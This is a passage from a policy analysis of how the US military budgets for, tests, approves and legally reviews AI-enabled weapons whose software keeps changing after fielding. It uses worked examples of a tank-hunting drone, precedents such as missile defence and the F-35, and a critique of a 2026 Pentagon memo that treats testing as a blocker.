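Licences can also add a large annual cost for the buyer. Officials on the Army's XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle with AI-assisted targeting, told GAO about proposals that priced the AI licence at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The total would have been more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. Officials on Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, said that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the infrastructure,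 such as cloud computing, that supports it afterwards.

Live trials might become somewhat cheaper if programmes could find available ranges more easily. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require a register of every test facility in the country that the department could use, including university and company facilities, and would allow regional test hubs.

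### Three accounts with different clocks

Congress provides most of the money for a weapon in three accounts, which officials call "colours" of money. The department has two years to commit research and development money, three for procurement money and one for most operations and maintenance money. These separate accounts suit a missile, which goes through development, production and maintenance in that order. Linchpin's officials told GAO that the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not match how AI works.

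The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 President's Budget Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming* (2025) explains that fixing code traditionally uses operations money and adding a capability uses research money, yet programmers often do both at once. Version 2 of the drone's recogniser, which the maker retrained on tanks with sheet-metal roofs, could count as either, because it restores the drone's ability to find tanks and also recognises something version 1 could not. If the maker charges for a new licence, the programme may need procurement money too. The department says that choosing the right account causes substantial delay, and that a wrong choice risks breaking the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend beyond what Congress has provided.

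Retests are also harder to fund late in the budget year. If enemy crews start welding roofs onto their vehicles in June, the retest may fall in August or September, when the year's operations money is nearly gone. Whatever remains expires on 30 September. In July 2025 the department asked Congress to let 5% of each operations account last for two years, so that it could cover late bills like this.

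Moving money between budget lines is slow as well. Under the rules the department described in 2025, it needed prior approval from Congress to move more than $15 million or 20% of a research or procurement line, whichever was less. If the drone's tests had a $2 million research line, the limit would be $400,000, so moving in $500,000 for one unplanned retest would need approval. The department asked for higher limits and an end to the 20% rule, which it said penalises small lines.

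Late budgets make this worse. The government has been running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Stopgap laws usually hold existing programmes near last year's spending and bar new ones. A programme that planned to start retesting this autumn may therefore have to wait, though its system is already in use.

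### A single line for software

Since fiscal 2021 Congress has let a few programmes pay for development, purchase and operation from one line in the research account, called budget activity 8. According to Federal News Network, Congress began with eight programmes and refused the Pentagon's request for a large expansion in 2022. The defence authorisation act for that year had listed 12 programmes, but Nextgov's *Funding for DOD's software pilots holds strong in 2022* (2022) reported that the appropriators, who control the money, funded only eight, at slightly higher levels.

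Supporters of the single line had good reason to object to separate accounts. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, found in 2019 that these accounts routinely "doom" software projects, according to Federal News Network. In *Pilot Is Paramount*, an article about one of the eight programmes, the U.S. Army blamed multiple accounts for delays, higher costs and networks more exposed to attack.

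The evidence that the single line solves these problems is weak. In *Measure and Assess the Effectiveness of Navy and DoD Pilot BA-08 (Software)*, a Naval Postgraduate School project, Bianco and Hujber (2024) reviewed four of the reports on the pilot that the department had sent to Congress. The programmes had improved, but most were also taking part in other reforms, so Bianco and Hujber could not attribute the improvement to the single line. They also had too little data to tell whether it worked better for commercial software or for software the department builds itself.

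Five years after it began, the line is still officially a pilot, though HigherGov's *Enterprise Platforms and Capabilities*, a page on a budget-data site, lists a fiscal 2026 request of $402.8 million for one data programme under it. In 2025 the department proposed a broader change, which would let software programmes use any of the three accounts for the whole cycle of work. The House committee's text would write much the same rule into permanent law, naming testing as one of the stages that any account could pay for, and would give the department a year to revise its regulations. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a Senate vote to begin debate on the Senate's own bill had failed eight days earlier, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. There was no public sign of a final act by early December.

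In March 2024 a commission set up by Congress went further and proposed organising the defence budget around capabilities instead of phases, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress has been reluctant because separate accounts help members see what they are paying for. Jerry McGinn, a specialist in government contracting, told FCW (2021) that the executive branch wants as much flexibility as it can get, while Congress wants oversight.

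The risk to testing is a good reason for Congress to be cautious about merging the accounts. With a single budget line, a programme manager could pay for a retest in the week the unit needs it, but could also spend the test money on a new feature without anyone outside the programme noticing. If Congress does merge the accounts, it should ask programmes to report their spending on testing separately.

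### Baselines for a bill with no end date

Officials measure a major weapon programme's cost growth against an agreed estimate called its baseline. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, a programme whose unit cost rises 25% above its current baseline faces cancellation unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it should continue. Unit cost is the money for development, procurement and any special construction, divided by the number of units. It excludes the cost of operating the system.

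If the army pays for the drone's retests with operations money, the $60 million in the worked example is not counted in the unit cost. The law therefore gives programmes a reason to postpone testing. With 1,000 drones, postponing $10 million of the initial tests until the drones are in service would lower the official unit cost by $10,000, though the army would spend the same amount.

Life-cycle cost estimates include operations, but the estimator has to assume how long the system will serve. In the example, testing costs $60 million for 10 years of service, $80 million for 15 and $120 million for 25. Estimators face the same problem with fuel and spare parts, but they have decades of records for those and none for retests. The number of retests also depends on the enemy and the supplier as well as the army.

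One remedy would be to set a baseline for the yearly rate instead of the total. The drone's rate is $4 million, and programme officials would have to explain an increase of a quarter, to $5 million, which would happen at six releases a year without automation. Software-route programmes need such a measure even more, because the department has generally not treated them as major programmes and because a "unit" of software means little. Officials on Project Maven told GAO that they had studied AI costs over time to build an estimate that includes sustainment, which suggests that a programme with several years of records can set such a baseline.

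### What testers need from the contract

To retest the drone, the army needs the exact model file from the maker and the right to keep a frozen copy. It also needs the training images, or at least a full record of them, so that testers can keep them out of the tests. Finally, it needs the logs from drones in service and the right to share results with the other services and with rival suppliers. In guidance issued in April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to test with data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble real use as closely as possible, and to include contract terms on ownership and avoiding vendor lock-in.

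Several of the 13 programmes learned this late. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assesses storm damage from aerial images, but did not obtain certain data rights when it signed, so it could not share the model's output with its federal and state partners. For another tool, which helps draft disaster plans, FEMA used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, but that contract did not allow it to require further testing from the vendor after the award.

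Maven had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs it, told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined requirements to get it quickly. Staff then found they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the work needed. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts. The agency also held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and programme staff on data rights, but officials still wanted more training on the clauses.

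A buyer who leaves out these rights will be in a weak position to negotiate for them later. Suppose that switching the drone to another maker's recogniser would mean repeating $12 million of the initial campaign. The present maker could then charge almost $12 million more than a rival for access to its records before the army would save money by switching. If the army owned the labelled images, it could test a rival's model on them straight away, and switching would cost less. Officials on some of the more established purchases told GAO that the government should prioritise owning data over buying algorithms. For retesting they are surely right, since a good set of labelled images can outlast several models.

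Congress may strengthen the government's position. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found that both chambers' bills make "government purpose rights" the default, which would broadly let the government use and share a contractor's data for its own purposes but not commercially. The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants contractors to justify any limits they place on technical data. Field notes that the Senate defines the rights more narrowly and does not settle how they would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, who may well have built the model. Field discusses both provisions alongside the campaign to let soldiers repair their own equipment, so it is uncertain how well they would cover training images or model files.

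### When the supplier sets the pace

Most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for AI as a service, in which the vendor keeps providing the model and its output. GAO found that this can often be the better choice, because AI needs continuing assessment, which a one-off purchase does not provide for. Some officials thought the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the algorithm did.

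The drawback is that the vendor then chooses the number of releases. If the drone's maker went from four releases a year to 12, and the army had automated none of its testing, the yearly test bill would rise from $4 million to $8 million without any decision by the army. The contract can limit this by giving the army notice of each change, the right to stay on a tested version for a year, and a contribution from the maker to retests the army did not ask for. The maker would presumably raise its price in return, but the army would at least see the cost before it signed.

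Government policy may also push the number up. The House committee's text sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would keep the existing test rules in force and require a registry of each system's versions and performance, which would help testers.

A vendor can also stop providing a model, as Apple did with some of Maven's algorithms. An army then has to pay for a new model and new tests at a time it did not choose. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves.

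Regular testing gives some protection here. GSA runs leading models through the same performance tests over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. A buyer who does this already knows how rival models perform if its current supplier leaves. The Pentagon has also spread its commitments, signing agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in July 2025. However, GAO has warned that such agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing regulations, risk reducing transparency and accountability.

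### Too few people who can test

Extra funding cannot quickly supply enough people to design and judge these tests. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. Staff buying a tool for veterans' benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. The agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity reported delays because it lacked data scientists and security specialists. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said no well-defined, universal AI tests exist yet, so each programme needs somebody who can devise its own.

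The number of people required grows with the number of releases. If a retest occupies five people for six weeks, one team can complete about eight a year. A hundred programmes with four releases each would then need 50 teams, or 250 people, and with 12 releases each they would need 750 people. These figures are again illustrative. There is no public count of the department's qualified AI testers. Hegseth expected the 2025 cuts to the independent test office to save money, but they have also reduced the number of experienced testers in one of the places where programmes would look for them.

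Programmes can hire outside testers, and Linchpin has a contract for test services. But testing firms recruit from the same small pool of people, and a firm that tests models for the army may also want to sell models to it.

Agencies also waste some of the expertise they have. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse in regions that its training images did not cover. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues, and FEMA renewed the service for 12 more months. FEMA had retired the model by February 2026. GAO found that none of the four agencies required staff to record such lessons, and all four agreed to change that. Until they do, one programme may pay testers to find problems that staff on another have already found.

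### Whether it costs more in the end

Officials who favour early and continuous testing argue that it pays for itself. The argument is strongest before a purchase. Maven's staff gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing to a larger one. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, but retired it in January 2023 without putting it into production because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the extra cost. Early testing of the drone could also save money. If there is a 30% chance of a fault that would cost $3 million to correct in design and $30 million after production, finding it early saves $8.1 million on average.

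That saving comes once, in the initial campaign. The yearly bill has to be justified by the chance that each retest stops a bad release. Suppose one release in 20 contains a fault that would ground the drones and cost $10 million to fix. The expected loss is $0.5 million per release, the same as the cost of a retest in the example. If retests catch only four in five of these faults, each one saves $0.4 million on average, which is less than the army pays for it.

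Continuing certification could easily cost the army more money than it saves, and no public data on military AI would settle the question. But that comparison leaves out the people in a lorry that a weapon misidentifies as a tank after a bad software release. The risk to them justifies retesting a weapon much more than it justifies retesting, say, the chatbot that GSA uses to answer questions about building maintenance.

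## What happens to the schedule when there is no final test

Retests take time as well as money. For the anti-ship missile that uses no machine learning, the Navy loses most of that time once. The large order has to wait for initial operational testing, so everyone plans backwards from the order date. For the Navy to place the order in October, the independent test office has to report by the summer, sailors need the range months before that, and the factory has to finish the test missiles earlier still. This requirement also gives testers some leverage, because a maker who wants the order has good reason to deliver missiles and data on time.

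A system that its maker keeps retraining has no final test. An army could hold one large test before it orders 1,000 tank-hunting drones, but the target-recognition software will have changed by the time the factory has built them. While testers assess each new release, programme managers have to decide which version the troops will use.

### What takes the place of the gate

One substitute for a final test is to field each version in stages. Suppose the army loads a new recogniser onto four drones, which fly twice a day for 30 days, before it updates the other 996. A fault that appears on 1% of flights has a 91% chance of appearing at least once in those 240 flights. A fault that appears once in 1,000 flights has only a 21% chance, and it would appear about twice a day after the full fleet was updated. Staging helps only with faults that somebody notices, and it delays the update by a month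 for most of the fleet.

An official can instead approve a version for part of its job, as when the army let version 2 of the recogniser report tanks but not attack them. The unit gets some benefit straight away, but the programme then has two fielding dates, and the second can slip without much protest because the drones are already in use.

Rolling releases move furthest from a schedule built around a final test. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), written by a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes Kessel Run, an Air Force programme that builds software for the centres that plan air operations. It delivered new software about once a week. Across all its applications, a release came every 3.3 hours on average, and code was running in operations about eight hours after the team committed to it. Testers work alongside the developers, but the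 programme routinely accepts the risk of releasing software before testing has formally finished. Faults that users report go into the same list of work as those that testers find.

Kessel Run's staff said that they and the testers often disagreed about when testing was "done", and that operational testers often judged the software against requirements its users no longer had. The programme can work at this speed partly because none of this software is safety-critical. A planner whose screen stops working can go back to yesterday's version, but restoring an earlier version of a drone's software cannot undo an attack.

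The Pentagon's developmental test office wants more programmes to test continuously. USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment*, a page from the research and engineering branch that oversees the office, proposes replacing separate test events with a "continuum" of testing from early research until after fielding. In December 2025 GAO found that department policy did not include this approach and that programmes across the department had not adopted it.

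### A release every 30 days and a retest of 90

Testing falls behind rolling releases when it takes longer than the gap between versions. If a supplier releases a model every 30 days and a full retest takes 90, one test team can cover a third of the releases. The army can use an older tested model, a new untested one, or a fairly new one that is only partly tested.

| Arrangement | Releases with a full retest | Age of the model in service |
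|---|---|---|
| One team, always taking the newest release | One in three | 90 to 180 days, 135 on average |
| One team, taking every release in order | One in three, with a growing backlog | 270 days old when the fourth model enters service, and rising |
| Three teams, starting 30 days apart | All | 90 to 120 days, 105 on average |
| One team, with a partial retest of 30 days | None | 30 to 60 days, 45 on average |
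| No retest | None | 0 to 30 days, 15 on average |

Testing every release in order is the worst choice, since the team falls further behind each month and ends up approving models that the supplier may have withdrawn. Skipping two releases out of three is much better, and for many jobs a four-month-old model would be good enough.

Tripling the number of testers reduces the average age by only 30 days, because extra teams test more versions without testing any of them faster. If a retest takes 90 days and starts on the day of release, no number of teams could meet the Pentagon's rule that the latest models should be in use within 30 days of public release. The department would have to shorten the retest or persuade suppliers to hand over each model 60 days before its release.

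If the army shortens the retest, it usually keeps the automated tests and drops the live trials with operators, which take longest to arrange. It can justify this only if the new model differs little from the old one, and with a frontier model it will often not know whether it does until it has run the tests.

### Missile defence: deployed first, tested ever since

The United States fielded weapons with unfinished testing long before this queue existed. In 2004 it deployed Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system of interceptor rockets meant to hit long-range missiles in space, which it is still testing. According to *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, the ten intercept tests up to February 2005 used prototypes and substitute parts instead of production interceptors. All the test interceptors were launched from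 Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific.

According to Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021), five of the first seven tests hit their target, with the last hit in October 2002. The next hit came in September 2006, when an interceptor of the deployed type destroyed a target warhead for the first time, as Defense Tech's *Score One for Missile Defense* (2006) reported. For about two years before that, the United States relied on a design that had never succeeded in an intercept test.

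The official count has since improved. The Missile Defense Agency (2018) reported 10 successful intercepts in 18 attempts since 1999. A 2021 copy of its fact sheet gave 12 in 19, so the agency seems to have counted one test as two intercepts. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) described the December 2023 success as the 13th. If the agency made no other attempts in between, and each test counts once, the system has hit its target in 12 of 20 tests, with five hits in the ten tests up to February 2005 and seven in the ten since.

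Seven successes in the last ten tests would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%, even if all ten were independent trials of one design. The tests did not all use one design, and the interceptor in the 2023 test carried an upgraded kill vehicle, the part that strikes the warhead, according to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*.

Early deployment was attractive because the alternative was to have no defence against these missiles during testing. Testing then went slowly, with ten intercept tests in the 17 years from September 2006. The size and cost of each test probably explain much of this. But deployment had also removed one reason to hurry, because the system was already on duty regardless of the next test's result.

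### The F-35: a gate that moved

The F-35 fighter did complete its initial operational testing, but years late, because it had to wait for 64 simulated combat trials. The programme finished these on 21 September 2023. By then the factory had built over 900 aircraft, all officially part of low-rate production, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The trials needed a simulator because, as the Defense Science Board explains, open-air ranges cannot stage a full assessment of such an aircraft. To show that the simulator could be trusted, testers had to fly the same missions in real jets and compare the results.

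The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, after the maker had delivered more than 990 aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Clears Long-Delayed Full-Rate Production Milestone* (2024). The approval came nine years after the F-35 entered service and a month after the independent test office reported serious shortcomings, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report Noted F-35 Deficiencies A Month Before Full-Rate Pentagon Go Ahead*.

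The test also covered an old version of the software. The office (DOT&E) based its main report on a standard called Block 3F. An earlier DOT&E report shows that several versions of the next standard, Block 4, had already finished flight tests in fiscal 2021. DOT&E (2024) therefore had to add an annex on software that the services had fielded after Block 3F. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* says that the office did not expect operational testing of the following upgrade to begin before 2026, two years after jets with the new equipment started to arrive.

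GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) found that contractors were also delivering engines and aircraft late, and that this had become worse over the last few years. Even so, the software on a conventional aircraft, which changes every year or so, got several versions ahead of testing. Under the same process, a language model that changes every month would get dozens of versions ahead.

The F-35 also shows that an approval gate has little effect when officials keep buying before a programme passes it. The department could order hundreds of "low-rate" aircraft while full-rate production awaited approval. Limiting orders gives even less control over an AI-enabled system whose maker can copy software to the whole fleet overnight.

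### The case for speed

Some officials think waiting is the greater danger. The fullest statement of this view is the AI strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", so the memo makes the 30-day rule a primary criterion for buying models. It also lists test and evaluation, certification, authorisations to operate, contracting and hiring among the "blockers" to remove.

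The memo sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It also names seven "pace-setting projects", including the Agent Network for battle management. The units and offices that will use them are to carry out the first demonstrations within six months. Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means that a model does what its makers and users intend.

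Hegseth made the same point in a speech at SpaceX that month. He said that barriers such as test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The argument can also be put in terms of deaths, though neither the memo nor the speech does so. Suppose a new model that warns convoys of attack drones would save one life every ten days, and a full retest takes 90 days. Waiting for the retest then means nine deaths the model could have prevented. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the new model has a serious fault, which causes one death a day until somebody notices and goes back to the old one. If the unit would notice within 30 days, then on average fielding the model at once saves 8.1 lives and causes at most three deaths. If nobody would notice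 until the retest ended on day 90, it causes nine deaths on average, and the army should wait.

A supporter of testing could accept this calculation but dispute the numbers, above all how quickly troops would notice a fault. Hegseth's memo is optimistic on this point. It calls for putting AI in operators' hands, gathering feedback "within days not years" and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. The war in Ukraine supports the concern about enemy adaptation, since cycles of countermeasures there take months or weeks. Fast feedback is more doubtful, because operators readily report a frozen screen but may never learn that a target was wrong. The memo requires monthly figures on deployment speed, and measures of usage and mission impact, but no count of failures.

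Congress wrote the one-time initial operational test into law, so the board cannot waive it for a major programme. The monitoring plans and the triggers for retesting are in the department's own manuals, and the board may be able to waive those. The memo does not specify which rules the board should waive, but a board that used its power freely could remove much of the monitoring and retesting meant to follow the final test, while the test itself stayed in place. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, objects that it turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception".

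### The reply from Kane and Chaudhry

Kane and Chaudhry responded to the strategy in War on the Rocks in August 2026. They agreed that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but argued that the department now lacked the means to evaluate what it was adopting, a "capacity problem" that the board could not solve with waivers.

The department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations, even with rules waived, and has since said nothing about the state of the projects. Because it has not explained the delay, outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was a shortage of testers, computing power or data, or simply an ambitious deadline.

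Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025 and gave it seven days to carry out the cut. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The department's responsible-AI office began to build clearer test processes in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and a return-to-office order. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. For many evaluations, the department relies on benchmarks that its suppliers provide.

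Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed testing slows adoption, because operators will not use a model whose failures nobody has documented. This is plausible, but they give no figures for it. They also warn of the opposite problem, that operators will trust a model too much because it is fluent and gives precise coordinates. If that happens, rushed testing would not slow adoption, and the harm would come later.

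Their figures also make it less likely that testing is the main cause of delay. An authority to operate on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and accrediting a Pentagon computing facility can take six to 18 months, or over two years if it is classified or complex. If a new version of a model came out every 30 days, the authorised version would be at least 12 releases old by the time its authorisation came through. Cutting the retest from 90 days to 30 would hardly matter in that case, unless the department also moved to continuous authorisation, which Congress has now written into law.

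### How much of the delay testing causes

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026), which covers weapons in general, found that the largest programmes take just over 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from ten years in 2019. The new average leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new delivery date, so it will probably rise. Since the previous assessment, two programmes had postponed that delivery by about a year or more, and eight others had delayed earlier steps, such as operational testing or the full-rate production decision, without changing the delivery date.

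Programmes blamed their delays on immature technology, software faults and poor test results, among other things. A poor test result differs from the other causes because it reveals a fault that was already there, and the time goes on repairing it. Without the test, the fault would still be in the weapon. GAO had made this point in its December 2025 review of test policies, which called testing "the canary in the coal mine" for programmes that began with unrealistic plans.

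The July report is good evidence that those early decisions matter. Of 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started in the middle tier with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO recommended that programmes on fast routes start with mature technology or develop it separately, and the department agreed.

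The December review did find delays within testing itself. Air Force testers said they depend on acquisition officials to obtain data and models through the contract, which had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation with the contractor. They also said programmes had usually learned what a test found only after the report was signed. Nearly half of the eight programmes GAO examined had not asked testers for advice on their acquisition strategies. Navy testers added that many programmes put off testing while they dealt with other problems, so testing appears late because the programme is behind schedule.

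GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly to bring testers in early, test in repeated cycles with up-to-date digital models, and collect users' views throughout. The department accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on formal agreements with users, because it thought its policy already covered this. In their written comments in November 2025, the department and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified that the delays had several causes. Two months later, Hegseth named test and evaluation as a blocker in his memo.

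The Defense Science Board found that testing can slow programmes down, and so can cutting it short. Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers often work one after another and hand over results badly, so they repeat work. Enemy weapons also improve in the years between when a requirement is written and the operational test, so a system that meets its specification can fail in realistic conditions. The test ranges need about $6.5 billion of unfunded building work, which would take 65 years at $100 million a year.

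But the board also found that middle-tier programmes had taken large risks by compressing their tests, and then lost time when problems emerged as they put the parts together. Recent hypersonic missile programmes had skipped testing components gradually and gone straight to flights of complete missiles, most of which failed. The board considered merging the Pentagon's test oversight offices and concluded that this was unlikely to speed up testing.

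None of these sources gives a figure for testing's share of the delay, and the share must vary widely. If the final test and its report took 18 months of a 12-year programme, abolishing them would save at most an eighth of the time, and less if the testers would have found something that needed repair. If a new model arrives every 30 days and each one needs a 90-day retest, testing could account for nearly all of the wait. Hegseth's complaint therefore fits frontier models much better than ships and aircraft.

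The Defense Science Board thought existing test processes were generally adequate for AI that recognises major combat vehicles, because those vehicles change slowly. That judgement looks too relaxed after Ukraine, where crews can alter a tank's appearance in an afternoon. For devices that counter roadside bombs, where the enemy adapts in days or hours, the Board recommended automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results. Testers have no time to check what a jammer learns during a sortie, so its makers have to limit what it can take in and what it can do, and testers have to check those limits before it takes off.

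## Who answers for a system whose approval is never final

If a jammer passes those checks and still does harm, investigators will want to know who approved it. For the anti-ship missile without machine learning, they could find out from the files. The Director of the independent test office signed an opinion on the tests, and an official signed the decision to go to full-rate production. Both documents are dated, so investigators could compare them with what people knew at the time.

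The production decision also gave an official with doubts a chance to refuse. Without a signature, the factory would have stayed at its low rate. Under open-ended certification, the default is usually the reverse. The unit already has the drones, new software arrives over a network, and the unit uses it unless somebody intervenes.

A single signature has weaknesses too. It can come too late to matter, as it did for the F-35, and it goes out of date as the system changes. Suppose a drone serves for 15 years, its maker releases four updates a year, and officials change posts every three years. The person who approved the drone will be in the job for at most a fifth of its service life, and will have signed for only one of its 61 versions.

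### One lorry and six decisions

Suppose the army lets version 2 of the tank-hunting drone's recogniser, which the maker retrained on tanks with sheet-metal roofs, carry out attacks from August. In September a drone reports a roofed tank on a road. The operator approves the target, and the drone destroys a lorry carrying sheet metal and kills two people. Investigators question everyone whose work led to the attack:

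- The developer's contract set a minimum accuracy, and version 2 met it. Its engineers had noticed that sheet metal raised the recogniser's tank scores, but the contract did not require them to report this.
- The programme manager classed version 2 as a repair, because the drone had been able to find these tanks in April. Under the programme's own plan, a repair needed only a short retest.
- The testers showed version 2 the old images and 299 new civilian vehicles, and it made no mistakes. None of the vehicles was carrying sheet metal, which the testers recorded on page 14 of their report.
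- The approving official had signed for version 1. The approval allowed later versions to replace it if they passed the retest, so nobody sent version 2 to the official.
- The commander knew that the drone had approval for the region, but not which version it carried, and sent it over a road that serves a metal market.
- The operator had a few seconds to look at a grey, roofed shape that the recogniser had labelled a tank.

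The testers' statistical claim was still true. If one civilian vehicle in 200 carries sheet metal and version 2 mislabels one in 30 of those, it mislabels about one civilian vehicle in 6,000, far below the 1% limit. Testers would find the fault in only about 5% of random samples of 299 vehicles.

Investigators can criticise all six people, but none of them decided that version 2 was safe enough to use in attacks. The official had made that decision only for version 1, and the others assumed that somebody else had made it for version 2. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The operator and the commander were closest to the deaths and are the easiest to blame, though they knew least about the software. The programme manager's decision to call the update a repair mattered most, because it shortened the tests and meant that the official never saw the update.

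The state still answers under international law for what its forces do, whichever version of the system they used. None of the six is likely to be criminally liable, since an honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime. The open question is mostly about professional accountability, meaning who loses a post and who has to change the process.

Spreading responsibility can also make a fault more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose the developer, the programme manager, the testers and the operator would each catch a fault 80% of the time if they thought nobody else was looking. If their checks are independent, all four miss it 0.16% of the time. If each relies on the others and catches only 40%, all four miss it 13% of the time, or 81 times as often.

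Many people also work on a conventional missile, but the official who signs its approval receives the Director's report, which describes the gaps in testing. For the drone, nobody with the power to refuse approval had to read page 14.

### What the supplier answers for

The developer's silence about sheet metal could matter in court. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, an article by British barristers, warns that courts in several jurisdictions have been willing to question companies, and the people who run them, about what they supplied and what they knew. It names no cases, and barristers who advise arms makers have some interest in stressing the risk. The article is stronger on the practical point that government reviewers need evidence from the developer's architecture, training data and test results, so a developer that keeps this evidence in order largely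 sets the pace of each review.

American law gives military contractors considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

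Updates make this defence harder to use. The army approved an accuracy figure, but nobody specified how a retrained network should treat sheet metal. A developer that did not disclose its engineers' observation would probably also fail the condition about warnings. But a court might reject claims by the families of the people in the lorry before it even considered the defence. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court barred claims over the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down in 1988, including claims against companies that had helped to build the ship's air-defence system.

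The contract is therefore likely to do more than a lawsuit. An army can require the developer to list known weaknesses with every release. Pump Court Chambers advises developers to log exactly what changes between versions and what each change affects, and to supply proof of compliance with each update. Such a log would have recorded the sheet-metal problem before the retest.

### Whether a retrained weapon is a new weapon

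A military lawyer also has to sign off on a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state in the treaty that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). The treaty does not define "new", so it is unclear whether the lawyer's approval still holds after the system is retrained.

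Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that an existing weapon becomes new when somebody materially changes it. Software that defends a state's own networks would need another review if programmers modified it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone that engineers made lighter to save fuel would not. On this view, states do not have to review AI-enabled weapons continuously. Australia's 2024 guide, by contrast, extends legal review of autonomous weapons through their time in service.

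Britain's test for when a system needs another review appears stricter than Buchan's. Buchan quotes the rule in the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. The document presents the reviews as a way to assure commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful.

The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, explain that soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they substantially change a fielded system's intended use or expected effects. They discuss a scenario from a May 2025 symposium, much like the case of the roofed tanks, in which an enemy puts tyres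 on its tanks, friendly sensors stop recognising them, and programmers update the software. McKee and Colclough don't say whether that update needs a new review, but they urge the Army to decide when retraining requires one.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal checks into military AI, takes a firmer line. If retraining or learning in the field changes a system's behaviour, the duty to review should apply again, because the system in use is no longer the one that lawyers reviewed. The different tests lead to different answers for two changes to the tank-hunting drone:

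| View | What calls for a new review | Recogniser retrained on roofed tanks | Same model compressed for a cheaper chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchan | A material change | Arguable | Probably no |
| US Army rules | A substantial change in intended use or expected effects | Arguable | Probably no |
| Britain | Any change in use or capability | Yes, because it finds tanks it used to miss | Probably no |
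| ICRC guide of 2006 | A change of function, or modification after an earlier review | Yes | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Australia | Review continues while the weapon is in service | Yes | Yes, though it could be brief |
| *Law at the Speed of AI* | A change in behaviour | Yes | Only if its answers change |

The two "arguable" entries are difficult. The recogniser is still meant to find tanks, so its intended use has not changed. Its effects have changed, but only tests can show that, as with Hegseth's rule on repeat safety reviews. Buchan's position is therefore closer in practice to Australia's than it looks.

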